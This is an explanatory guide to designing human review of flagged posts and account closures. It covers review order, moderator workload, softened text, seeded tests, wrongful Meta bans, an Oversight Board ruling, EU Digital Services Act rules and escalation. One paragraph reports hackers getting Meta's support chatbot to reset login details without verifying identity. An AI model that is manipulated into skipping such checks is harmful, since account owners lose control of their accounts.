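1. **The item and the rule.** The reviewer reads the reply and the rule on threats, without the score. The screen can show that 47% of flags in this queue are right, since that figure is the same for every post there.
2. **The parent thread.** She reads the parent, any later answer from the target, and earlier exchanges between the two users.
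3. **A provisional finding.** She chooses "violation", "no violation" or "not enough context", and marks the words or post that decided it.
4. **The classifier's verdict.** She sees the score, the passage behind it, what the classifier didn't use, and arguments on both sides.
5. **The history.** If she still thinks the post breaks the rule, she opens the relevant violations. If the rule covers repeated conduct, she needs them before step 3.
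6. **The penalty.** She sees what removal would trigger and confirms or changes the action.

The reviewer can change her finding after step 3, but she has to name the evidence that changed it, and the software keeps both versions. The evidence should be something she didn't know before, such as "The same account sent this message to six other people." "The score was high" shouldn't be enough. If a second reviewer takes the case later, the platform may want to hide the first finding from them.

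In the match version of the invented case, the reviewer reads "Rematch at nine. Bring a better team this time" and records "no violation: they are arranging a game". Then she sees the classifier's score, 0.91, and its reason, "Names a target and a time". She had already read the target and the time in the reply, and the classifier hadn't used the parent post, so she has no reason to change her mind. She can leave the reply up without opening the strike record.

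In the break-up version, she records "not enough context" and opens the rest of the thread. Suppose nothing in it shows whether the writer is a friend or a former partner. The classifier's reason doesn't help her either, but her own estimate from the reply and its parent is already well above the 20% threshold for removal. She then finds the reversed strike in the history. The penalty screen shows whether the software still counts that strike, and so whether removing the reply would wrongly close the account.

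### Is there time for six steps?

A serious objection is that queues allow only seconds per item. The Snapchat moderators averaged 18 seconds, but when they saw only the post, individual averages ranged from under 7 seconds to 45. None of them had a thread or a history to read.

Spending more time on each post requires more staff. In a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that allowed 36 seconds per tweet, about 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. If the full sequence took 90 seconds, German would need about 2,500 moderators. If only a fifth of posts needed the full sequence, the average would be about 47 seconds and German would need about 1,300 moderators.

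So a platform should reserve the full sequence for two kinds of case:

- Removal would suspend or close the account.
- The reviewer is unsure, or chooses "not enough context".

For the rest, she can see the post, its parent, the highlighted words and the verdict together. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division, in which language models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons in hard ones. The extra steps may also add less work than they seem to, since most of the Reddit moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey already left the queue to look for context. Having it on one screen could save them time.

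Software could also pick out the hard cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a second model that estimates when a language model's moderation decision is likely to be wrong, so that only those cases go to people. Shi and colleagues' results suggest caution about this approach. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the better of their two models stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their methods for choosing between the human's answer and the model's scored 0.3 points lower on average than always using whichever source was better overall. The likely penalty and the reviewer's own doubt are safer triggers, because neither depends on predicting when the classifier is wrong.

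### Blurred images and softened wording

Platforms can also show the item itself in stages, blurring a violent image or softening an abusive comment until the reviewer chooses to see the original. *HateBuffer* cites experiments in which blurred or grey images improved moderators' emotional responses without hurting their performance, and letting moderators reveal parts of a blurred image reduced their distress further.

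Its own experiment with text was less encouraging. The 80 participants, 11 of whom had moderated before, reviewed 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. They were split into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments with targets and offensive words marked, another saw the targets covered, and a third saw softer wording written by a language model. The fourth first saw comments with covered targets and softer wording, but could click to see the originals.

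| Group | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Time for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | 18 minutes |
| Covered targets | 75% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| Softened wording | 80% | 67% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and in hateful comments deleted weren't significant. But with only 20 people per group and large differences between individuals, the experiment couldn't rule out that covering targets makes reviewers miss many more hateful comments. The changes also didn't measurably improve mood or reduce fatigue, possibly because people who saw milder words spent longer with each comment and often tried to guess the original.

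In interviews, participants in the fourth group said they opened originals because they felt responsible for deciding accurately. One checked the target when it could change the verdict, since blaming criminals for a country's decline is different from blaming women. Another looked when a softened phrase didn't fit the sentence around it. Some covers hid slurs, and participants who saw them then decided to delete the comment. Others avoided the originals to protect themselves, including one who opened the original wording only twice.

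Participants in all three groups with altered text also rated the hateful comments as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the originals. Altered text may be easier on the reviewer, but it could also lead her to choose too light a penalty, so she should see the original before deciding on one.

The case view shouldn't soften a short threat. Changing "you're dead tonight" to "you're in trouble tonight" would remove the word the reviewer has to interpret. Blurring makes more sense for graphic images, as long as the original is one click away.

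### Testing the order with seeded cases

A platform can test these designs by planting posts with known answers in the ordinary queue. Staff should include both wrong and correct flags, and give each case a realistic account and thread so that reviewers can't recognise it as a test. Several careful reviewers with full context should decide the answers beforehand. If they can't agree on a case, it shouldn't go into the test.

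The platform should then count agreement with right and wrong verdicts separately. *From Text to Trust* measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI verdicts that people agreed with. This measure is simple, but it includes mistakes people would have made anyway. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* counts only the cases where people followed wrong advice and unassisted reviewers had got the answer right, which requires a group who never see the verdict. *ComplLLM* (2026) adds another useful condition in its experiment on toxic chatbot replies, where each participant was shown short reasons but no verdict for some conversations.

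Platforms should also hide the verdict from reviewers in a small share of live cases. If reviewers tend to defer to the score, their decisions will make the classifier look more precise than it is. Engineers who train the next classifier on those decisions could reproduce the same mistakes.

Suppose the invented platform tests each of two designs on 100 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. The harm figures below use the earlier scores: 4 for leaving up a real threat, 1 for wrongly removing a reply, and 10 for wrongly closing an account.

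| Result | Verdict first | Item first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right flags | 95 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Agreed with wrong flags | 45 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Harm if only the reply is at stake | (45 × 1) + (5 × 4) = 65 | (33 × 1) + (17 × 4) = 101 |
| Harm if the account is at stake | (45 × 10) + (5 × 4) = 470 | (33 × 10) + (17 × 4) = 398 |

Both designs are 75% accurate, so measuring only accuracy would show no difference. But reviewers who see the item first make 12 fewer wrong removals and miss 12 more threats than those who see the verdict first. Based on these results, the platform should show the verdict first when removal would delete only a reply and the item first when it would close an account. It would need a larger test before relying on them, though, because with 100 wrong flags for each design, a gap of 12 could be chance. The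 same percentage gap with 300 wrong flags each probably wouldn't be.

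## Who is affected by a removal, and what must be checked before an account goes?

Suppose the penalty screen shows that the software still counts the reversed strike, so removing "you're dead tonight" would close the account. The platform also lists what would be lost with the account: seven years of photographs and messages, the login the owner uses for two other services, and the sports club's page, which has 300 followers and no other administrator. The club's members had nothing to do with the reply, but they would lose the page where they look up match times.

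A platform can usually restore a wrongly removed post without much lasting damage. Wrongly closing an account does more harm to more people, and some of it can't be undone. Before closing an account, a reviewer needs to know whether the owner wrote the offending posts, how serious and frequent they were, and whether a lesser penalty would protect the people they targeted.

### Who bears each error on a post?

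A wrong removal mainly harms the author, who loses the post and may get a strike, and the people who would have read the post. The harm is often small, but the number of cases is large. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. He added that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. At that rate, even two million removals a day would include 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes. Meta later reported that it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by early 2025.

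A missed violation mostly harms someone other than the author. It can harm the target of a threat or people shown in a picture, who may not even use the platform. One post in the Oversight Board's June 2026 account decision showed an identifiable couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport. The author claimed that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation. He also claimed that it had happened in his own country, which the Board found to be false. A reviewer who considered only the author and his readers would overlook the couple, who had the most to lose.

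Other people may need a post as news or evidence. Someone who receives a threat might post a screenshot of it to ask for help, and the screenshot contains the same words as the threat. Investigators also rely on violent footage. *Video Unavailable* (2020), a Human Rights Watch report, found that about 11% of the social media items the organization had cited in its reports were no longer online, though some may have been deleted by the people who posted them. A platform can often hide a post from the public and still preserve the evidence by keeping a copy for the police or a court.

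Wrong removals also affect some groups more than others. Haimson, Delmonico and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users in the United States for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* and found that conservative, transgender and Black people reported more removals than other participants. Conservative participants often described removals of misinformation or hate speech that did break the rules. Transgender and Black participants more often described losing posts about their identity or about racism, which followed the rules or fell into a grey area. These are people's own accounts, so they can't establish how often the platforms were wrong, but they show why a higher removal rate isn't proof of bias by itself.

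In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (2024), Lee, Gligorić and colleagues studied posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five moderation algorithms, including language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans thought worse of the community and their place in it after seeing such a post suppressed. Because a removal can affect other users as well as the author, a reviewer should check whether the author is committing abuse or describing it.

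### What authors do after a removal

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied what Reddit users did after moderators removed their posts and explained why. Their data cover 11.8 million such explanations between 2021 and 2025. For each user, they estimated three scores between 0 and 1:

- Withdrawal, meaning an unusually large fall in posting.
- Resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals.
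- Compliance, meaning neither of these.

The average withdrawal score was 0.081 after removals for formatting errors and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. The average compliance scores were 0.878 and 0.765, respectively. Users were also less likely to withdraw when the explanation came from a bot than when it came from a human moderator's personal account or a shared team account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

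That finding is a weak argument for letting software handle threats. About 55% of the bots' explanations were about account problems, such as too few Reddit reputation points, compared with 15% to 18% of the human accounts' explanations. The gap in that finding persisted within each type of violation, but bots and people may still have handled different posts of the same type. The study is observational, and moderators may have banned some of the users who went quiet after serious violations.

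"Compliance" also doesn't mean that a user deserved the removal or learned from it. Someone whose harmless joke was removed and who kept posting as before would count as compliant. If they stopped posting instead, the platform might record one fewer problem user, even though the only mistake was the removal.

### What goes when an account goes

Closing an account can cut a business off from its customers. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas en Facebook* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes Camille and Calvin Hanson, who teach English from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta closed their accounts in March 2026 for alleged fraud and rejected their appeal a week later. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, Cheryl Gilson, a printer in Massachusetts, said that losing her account before graduation season and the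 holidays had cost her several thousand dollars compared with the previous year.

Friends and relatives lose contact too. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother interviewed by the same station, used Facebook to keep up with a son who lives a thousand miles away. Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman whose appeal Meta rejected within minutes, worried that friends would think she had blocked them. She works in marketing, and her potential clients could no longer see her portfolio.

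A closure can also spread to other accounts. In CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, a mother and daughter describe losing their linked accounts after Meta accused the daughter, a high-school senior, of sexually exploiting a minor. The report doesn't establish whether the link caused the second closure. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's case had opened new accounts to pay for customer support, which Meta then closed as attempts to get round the ban.

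These stories come from account owners, so it helps to separate what Meta has confirmed from what the owners believe.

| Owner | Account | What the owner reports | What Meta confirmed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson | English lessons, nearly a million followers | Wrong accusation of fraud | A mistake, and it restored the account | Infobae |
| Madison Archer | Beauty business in Australia, built over nine years | Ban in June 2025 after a video with her daughter | A mistake, and it restored the account | SmarterArticles, relaying ABC News |
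| Sarah Jane Solomon | Pictures of her dogs | Wrong accusation of child exploitation | "We got this wrong" | CBS News |
| Rachel Froio | Restaurant in Massachusetts | Ban in January 2026, perhaps over a video captioned "love these kids" | Nothing about her case | Boston 25 News |
| Cheryl Gilson | Printing business | Suspension in 2024, perhaps after an attempted hack | Nothing about her case | Boston 25 News |
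| Jasmine Ault | A 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts | Ban in September 2026, perhaps after a hack | No public explanation | SmarterArticles, relaying The Canadian Press |

Meta admitted the three mistakes after reporters contacted it. WMAR-2 News in Baltimore also got accounts back this way for two users, a private tutor and a college student. Both had been accused of child exploitation, and the student said Meta had refused to explain, citing "privacy and security reasons". The unconfirmed cases may also be mistakes, but nobody outside Meta can check because the owners don't know which post to defend.

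### When somebody else wrote the posts

Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025 Meta closed six accounts belonging to her and her businesses and accused her of sharing child exploitation material. She searched the group's photographs for anything that could have triggered the ban and found nothing. Then she remembered that Meta had recently warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lived in Atlanta.

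Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to consumer agencies and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of it worked. Meanwhile, sponsors who looked up the 17-year-old group found a page with 500 followers and suspected a scam. Meta restored the accounts after the Times asked about them.

The Times asked Meta about five closed accounts. According to Infobae, Meta replied that it had closed two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta maintained that it was right to close those two because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules.

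By Meta's count, two of the five closures were wrong, but four of the five owners had done nothing to deserve a ban. A newspaper chose these cases, so neither number is an error rate. The difference still matters when testing accuracy, because a reviewer who sees only the abusive material will correctly find a violation, and the test will count the closure as correct even if the owner did nothing to deserve a ban.

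Meta was right to remove the material and would have been right to lock the accounts at once. Before closing them permanently, though, it needed to establish that Rodney herself had posted the material, and its own login warnings suggested she hadn't. According to its launch announcement, Meta's newer software can already connect an unfamiliar login with a changed password and profile edits. The reviewer should see the same information on a timeline next to the posts. If someone logs in from a new country at 2:10, changes the password at 2:12 and publishes the account's first violation in seven years at 2:20, the owner probably didn't write the post.

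Signs of a hack aren't proof, though. An odd login may only mean that the owner traveled or bought a new phone, and an offender could create one to pose as a victim. Ault found a record of suspicious login attempts, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India, but a failed attempt doesn't give anyone control of an account. When the signs are unclear, the platform should lock the account and check the owner's identity before it decides on a penalty.

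The check for whether an account has been hijacked must be harder to fool than Meta's support chatbot was in 2026. *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that hackers got the chatbot to reset login details without verifying who they were. They seized accounts belonging to Sephora, the beauty retailer, and a senior US Space Force official, as well as the dormant Obama White House page. The article puts the number of accounts attacked at 34,000. A password reset through official support therefore doesn't prove that the owner asked for it, and sudden activity on an account that has been silent for years should count as a warning sign.

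The platform should also record why it restored an account. Meta restored the account of Roberto Suárez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, then suspended it again over copyright. It restored the account a second time soon after the Times asked about it. Constantin says the second ban came days after the first restoration, but the Times reported a gap of a few weeks. A note about the earlier mistake could have prompted the next reviewer to look more carefully.

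### Photographs for a doctor

A reviewer can check an image and still miss its context, as happened in a case Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud storage, and Google's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account two days after he took the photos.

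He lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. His phone service also came from Google, so he lost his number, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for other accounts. The police investigator couldn't reach him because neither his phone number nor his email worked, but the police concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account.

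Google defended its decision, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and that a later search of the account had found a worrying video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father didn't remember the video but thought it must have been an innocent family moment. A reviewer can't diagnose an infection from a photograph, though, and the best evidence of why the photographs were taken was the nurse's request, which they didn't show.

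A missed case of child abuse is so serious that platforms have good reason to act fast in hiding the file, preserving evidence and making any report the law requires. Speed matters much less for deleting an account owner's email or cancelling their phone number, which could wait until the owner has explained and any investigation has finished. If the police then clear the owner, someone should review the closure again in light of that.

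False accusations in this category harm account owners and may also slow the search for real abusers. George Dixon, an IT analyst from New Jersey, told CBS News that he feared a visit from the police or the FBI (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). An abuse investigator testified in a New Mexico trial against Meta that AI-generated reports were flooding investigators with false claims, according to press reports cited by CBS News.

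### The journalist and the account with 70,000 followers

The Oversight Board's decision concerns an account that Meta was right to close. It was the Board's first ruling on a permanent closure, and Meta itself had referred the case. The five posts included the two bullseye images, the insult aimed at the journalist, an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the picture of the couple on public transport.

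The journalist told the Board that the account's owner had a history of violence, had harassed her through several accounts and had stalked her offline. She said his posts had set off a wave of threats from his followers, and that she had taken security measures that restricted her life. Outsiders can't check everything she said, because the Board received no statement from the owner and withheld some details for her safety. The two images are strong evidence even without her statements.

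Meta can close an account for a single violation that it considers "egregious", even if the account is below the strike threshold. This account was close to the threshold but below it, so Meta based the closure on the two bullseye posts. Meta also cited the past year's violations and the owner's failure to respond to warnings. The Board upheld the closure and all five removals, and judged permanent closure to be the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

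The Board treated the large following as a reason to close the account, because more people might act on the threats. The Hansons' followers were a reason to be careful, because they included the customers of a legitimate business. A reviewer can therefore use a follower count to judge how much is at stake, but not whether to remove the account.

The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached its decision:

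- **Late review.** Meta found the threats only after the journalist's second complaint to her contacts there. The delay left her at risk, and the Board thought it had also cost the owner chances to understand his violations and change.
- **Vague factors.** In deciding whether a violation justifies closing an account, Meta considers things such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board found these so broad that two reviewers could look at the same account and reach different results.
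- **No middle step.** For a grave violation, Meta's policy offers nothing between permanent closure and leaving the strike system to run its course.

On Instagram, blocks on live video don't fill this gap. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the penalty would not affect many users. The Board suggested a read-only period instead, during which the account owner can browse but not post.

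Meta had never stopped this owner from posting, so his threats justify closing the account better than his record does. Meta doesn't need to give someone ten chances before closing his account if he paints a target on a real person's face in front of 70,000 followers.

Better factors would also change what the reviewer sees. When an account is reported, Meta checks its profile picture, name, strikes and a few recent posts. These might be enough to recognise a spammer, but they don't include logins or linked accounts.

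SMEX, a digital-rights organisation that works in West Asia and North Africa, argues that relying on personal contacts inside Meta amounts to discrimination. It received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026 and reports that platforms have become slower to respond. Someone who received the same threats but had no friend at the company might have had no way to get a second review.

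The decision doesn't oblige Meta to change any of this. It contains no formal recommendations, although WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had 60 days to respond to the Board's recommendations. Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out good practices for the whole industry and expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

### What European law makes a platform weigh

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, gives a clearer list of factors. It requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable time and after a warning. Before suspending anyone, the platform must examine the individual case and consider at least:

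- The number of manifestly illegal items in a given period.
- Their share of everything the user posted in that period.
- How serious the misuse and its consequences were.
- The user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

The share of an account's posts that are illegal puts their number in context, as the post count in the history panel does. For example, 20 illegal posts among 10,000 may come from a busy page that anyone can contribute to. But the seriousness of the posts has to count separately, or someone could hide a death threat among a thousand harmless ones.

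Intention matters most for hacked accounts. The material may be clearly illegal, but the owner didn't mean to publish it and may not have known about it. A reviewer can't judge intention from the post alone, so to follow Article 23 properly, a platform has to show her information about who was using the account.

The article requires suspension only in limited cases. It doesn't require one for a single illegal post, or for posts that break only the platform's own rules, such as a ban on legal nudity. The posts must be "manifestly" illegal, which, according to the Act's preamble, means that a layperson should be able to recognise the illegality without real analysis. The suspension is also temporary. A platform can still close an account permanently under its own terms, but Article 17 requires it to give the user reasons.

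Article 23 also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit clearly baseless ones, after warning them and weighing the same four factors. In the invented case, members of a rival club could be reporting everything the account publishes. A reviewer who can see that one person filed 30 reports this month, and that reviewers rejected 29, will read the remaining one more carefully.

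Platforms must publish the number of suspensions they impose under the article. That number needn't include permanent closures under a platform's own rules, so it can't be used to work out how many accounts a company closes. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the total number of closures and to separate those for a single violation from those that follow repeated strikes.

### Penalties short of closure

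A reviewer can use a lesser penalty only if the screen offers one. These measures would cover most of the situations in this section:

| Measure | What it stops | What continues | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lock | All posting and all changes to login details | The stored data and any shared pages | Signs of a hack |
| Block on contact | Messages, replies and tags aimed at one person, and views of their profile | Everything else | Harassment of one person |
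| Loss of a feature | Live video, for example | Ordinary posts | Violations committed with that feature |
| Read-only period | All new posts, comments and messages | Reading, and downloading data | Repeated violations in ordinary posts |
| Transfer of a page | The owner's control of a shared page | The page, under another administrator | The owner's account has to close but the page broke no rule |
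| Permanent closure | All use of the account | Access to the reasons and to a copy of personal data | A grave threat, or violations that continue after lesser penalties |

The measure should fit the way the user caused harm. A read-only period suits someone who keeps posting insults, but it doesn't protect a woman from a stalker, because he can still read her posts about where she will be. A block on contact has to hide her profile from him as well as stop his messages, and it should cover his other accounts. Even closing an account has limits, as the owner in the Oversight Board's case moved to other platforms, though he has a much smaller audience there.

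A reviewer who can always choose a milder penalty may avoid closing accounts that are dangerous. In the Roblox experiments, longer suspensions also reduced reoffending more than shorter ones. So a platform should list the violations that normally lead to closure, such as a credible threat to kill an identifiable person, and ask the reviewer to record a reason if she chooses something milder.

Closing an account and deleting its contents should be separate decisions. Meta told the Hansons it would permanently delete all their information, then later admitted they had done nothing wrong. If a platform keeps the data for several months, it can still restore the account when it discovers a mistake late. The owner should also be able to download photographs and messages unrelated to the violation, unless that would release illegal material, reveal a target's private details or interfere with an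 investigation.

### What to check before closing an account

Before a reviewer confirms a permanent closure, the case view should take her through these checks:

1. **Signs of compromise.** Are there unfamiliar logins, changed passwords or a sudden change in behaviour shortly before the violations? If so, she locks the account and has someone verify the owner.
2. **Severity.** What is the worst thing the owner did, and who could get hurt? One credible death threat can justify closure, but a series of mild insults may not.
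3. **Share of violating posts.** How many posts broke the rules, and out of how many over the same period? Reversed decisions don't count.
4. **Prior warnings.** Did the owner receive a warning about this kind of violation, in a language they understand, and have time to change?
5. **Lesser penalties.** Which has the platform already tried, and did any of them restrict the behaviour that caused the problem?
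6. **Other people.** Does the account run a page, employ anyone or share a link with a relative's account? Can another administrator take over?
7. **Access to data.** What will the owner be able to download, for how long, and how will the police or the target get any evidence they need?

When a threat is clear and immediate, the reviewer should remove the post and lock the account first, which takes seconds, and then complete all seven checks before anyone makes the closure permanent. For a network of thousands of fake accounts, the platform could check a sample and close the rest together, since those accounts are unlikely to contain anyone's personal photographs.

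In the match version of the invented case, the reply stays up and no penalty follows. The reviewer should still report the reversed strike, because the next removal, even a minor one, would close the account.

In the break-up version, she removes the reply. The software is about to close the account because it counts three strikes, but the platform overturned one of them, so she stops the closure. The other checks don't support closure either. The timeline shows no unfamiliar logins, so the owner probably wrote the reply, but the platform has never restricted him, and he could be a friend with a bad sense of humour. If the account published 600 posts in the past year, the reply and the one valid strike make up 0.3% of them. Her earlier estimate of 72% was barely above the 71% needed for closure.

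If the account holder is a former partner, he could still be on his way to the woman's home, so doing nothing would be reckless. The reviewer blocks him from contacting her or viewing her profile, stops him from posting, and saves a copy of the thread for the police. The club's page stays up, and the platform invites a second member to run it while someone finds out who he is.

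## When should a reviewer escalate, and to whom?

In the break-up version of the invented case, the woman has now answered the reply: "Please stop, you're scaring me. I'm only at the Mill Road flat until Sunday." The reviewer has already removed "you're dead tonight" and blocked its author from contacting the woman or viewing her profile. But the reviewer can't find out whether he knows the address and has no authority to give a user's details to the police.

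The answer is also evidence of whether the threat is real. If people write something like it four times as often after a real threat as after a harmless reply, the reviewer's estimate rises from 72% to about 91%. On the earlier figures, that is high enough to close the account, but closing it wouldn't protect anyone at Mill Road tonight.

A reviewer should escalate when someone else has knowledge or authority that could change the outcome. Doubt alone isn't enough. If a specialist would see the same content and know no more about it than the reviewer, escalating only adds a delay.

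### Matching the reason to the team

| Reason to escalate | Who should get the case | Example of a question | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear facts or language | A specialist in the language, region or type of harm | "Is this phrase a threat or a slogan?" | Hours |
| A rule that doesn't fit | The policy team | "Does the rule on threats cover obvious jokes?" | Days, with a temporary answer sooner |
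| A legal order or reporting duty | The legal team | "Is this court order genuine, and where does it apply?" | Whatever the law sets |
| Danger to life | An emergency team, which may contact the police | "Is somebody at risk tonight?" | Minutes |
| Unusually wide effects | Senior reviewers | "Should we close a page that a whole city uses for flood warnings?" | Hours |

If a case fits two rows, the reviewer should send it to both teams at once, because sending it to one team and then the other adds their delays together.

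Meta's documents cover most of these routes. Meta says its reviewers can pass a case to subject experts in its operations or content policy teams. Government requests go to specialised teams, which can remove a post immediately. Suspected child exploitation can also be reported outside the company. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) covers its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. United States law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. A front-line reviewer needs to recognise the material and know where to send it, but shouldn't have to work out whether that legal duty applies.

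Front-line reviewers at Meta can't apply some of its rules. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the example of violent threats against law enforcement officials, which only a team with more context could judge. Specialised teams could also keep up a post that broke a rule if it was newsworthy, or if it broke the rule's wording but not its purpose. At the time, about one in 10,000 posts identified for enforcement reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check, a system of extra reviews.

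A reviewer who doesn't know an exception exists can't tell when to ask for it. The case view should therefore list the escalation-only rules and exceptions next to the ordinary rule, even though she can't apply them herself.

### Is the case hard, or is the rule unclear?

A case can be hard even when the rule is clear. If the rule bans credible threats and the reviewer can't tell whether the author is a former partner, she needs a fact that the policy team can't supply, and rewriting the rule wouldn't help.

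Suppose a reviewer knows that the person who wrote a flagged post was joking with a friend, but the rule bans any statement that a person will die and has no exception for jokes. She has all the facts but still doesn't know what to do, so she should escalate the question to the policy team.

A reviewer can imagine two careful colleagues who know everything relevant about the post. If they would agree, the reviewer should look for the missing information. If they would still disagree, or would agree that the rule gives a silly result, the rule probably needs revising. Real disagreements are harder to interpret because one reviewer may have read the thread and the other may not.

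*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year report of December 2025, describes the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" from the 2022 protests in Iran. The words can mean "death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader, but protesters used them to mean "down with Khamenei". A Persian speaker could explain this to a reviewer, but only a policy decision could settle whether Meta's rule on threats should cover the slogan. Meta accepted the Board's reading and allowed the slogan in the context of the protests. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the pages, groups and accounts that the Board measured.

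Meta is also reconsidering how it treats "calls for death" in banter, music and figurative speech, according to the Board. Its decision could determine how reviewers handle the match version of the invented reply.

Loosening the rule can leave real threats up. The Board also warns that veiled threats need more intensive human review, with context, because Meta may leave too many of them up. A policy team that sees only wrongly removed jokes could write an exception broad enough to protect a stalker, so it should also test any new wording on real threats.

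### Getting the answer back to reviewers

A policy answer helps little if only one reviewer hears it. If the policy team allows an obvious joke but tells only the reviewer who escalated it, other reviewers will keep removing the same joke when other accounts post it.

Meta audits a sample of reviewers' decisions, partly to find gaps in its policies, and gives reviewers a tool for sending in suggestions, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. In 2018, Silver wrote that Facebook's auditors checked a sample every week and that reviewers had weekly check-ins with policy experts. A weekly meeting suits questions about a confusing rule but is too slow for a threat that could be carried out the same night. Many volunteer moderators consult each other during review, so they can often get an answer much faster.

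These channels mostly carry questions upwards. The answers should come back in four forms:

- A reply to the reviewer who asked, with the reason for the decision.
- A dated note in the case view for everyone who works with that rule, with one example that breaks it and one that doesn't.
- An update to any language model that applies the policy, followed by a test on old cases.
- A search for earlier removals that the new answer would reverse.

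A temporary answer also needs an expiry date. Meta allowed the Iranian slogan because of particular protests, and a reviewer who found an undated note years later could apply it to a different situation.

### Five reviews for some users

Extra review can do harm if it is slow or if the wrong users get it, and Meta's cross-check system had both problems. Cross-check gives certain posts more reviews before Meta acts against them, to avoid wrong removals. Meta introduced it in 2013, and by October 2021 its lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the lists a month earlier, using documents from a former employee, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

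When a listed user's post appeared to break a rule, it could go through up to five stages:

1. Software or a reviewer found a violation.
2. A regional team, with knowledge of the language and country, looked again.
3. The Early Response Team, which could apply the escalation-only rules and exceptions, reviewed it.
4. In difficult cases, that team consulted policy, legal, communications and public policy staff.
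5. On rare occasions, the company's global leadership decided.

The post stayed fully visible throughout the process, which ended if anyone found no violation, leaving the post up for good. The Early Response Team had more authority than the regional team but no language or regional expertise, so it relied on the regional team's translations and background notes.

Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the violation might be, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Syria and Afghanistan, and one decision took 222 days. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate imagery of another person without consent. It stayed online for over a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and got 56 million views.

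Stopping at the first "no violation" also favours leaving posts up. Suppose three reviewers judge a post separately, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The table compares a majority vote with a chain like Meta's, in which all three have to find a violation.

| Method | Harmless posts removed | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| All three must find a violation | 0.1% | 27.1% |
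| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The chain almost eliminates wrong removals, but a violating post stays up if any one of the three reviewers mistakenly clears it. Majority voting reduces both wrong removals and missed violations. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, particularly if all three read the same bad translation, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

Meta already has a system, Dynamic Multi Review, that sends some posts to more reviewers until most of them agree. The number of reviews depends on factors such as the post's views and potential harm. These factors seem a better basis for extra review than the author's name.

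### Did Meta favour important users?

Meta defended cross-check as protection for people such as journalists in conflict zones and community leaders who repost abuse to condemn it. The Oversight Board agreed that such people need protection, but it found that the programme seemed designed mainly to serve Meta's business. The lists included advertisers and celebrities, and Meta had no comprehensive way to decide which journalists or human rights defenders belonged on them. When choosing whom to list, Meta considered how senior the executives dealing with a mistake would be. It gave its "extremely high severity" tag to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive.

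As with account closures, wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving it up both do more harm when the audience is large. A large audience is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly rather than leave it up for 12 days.

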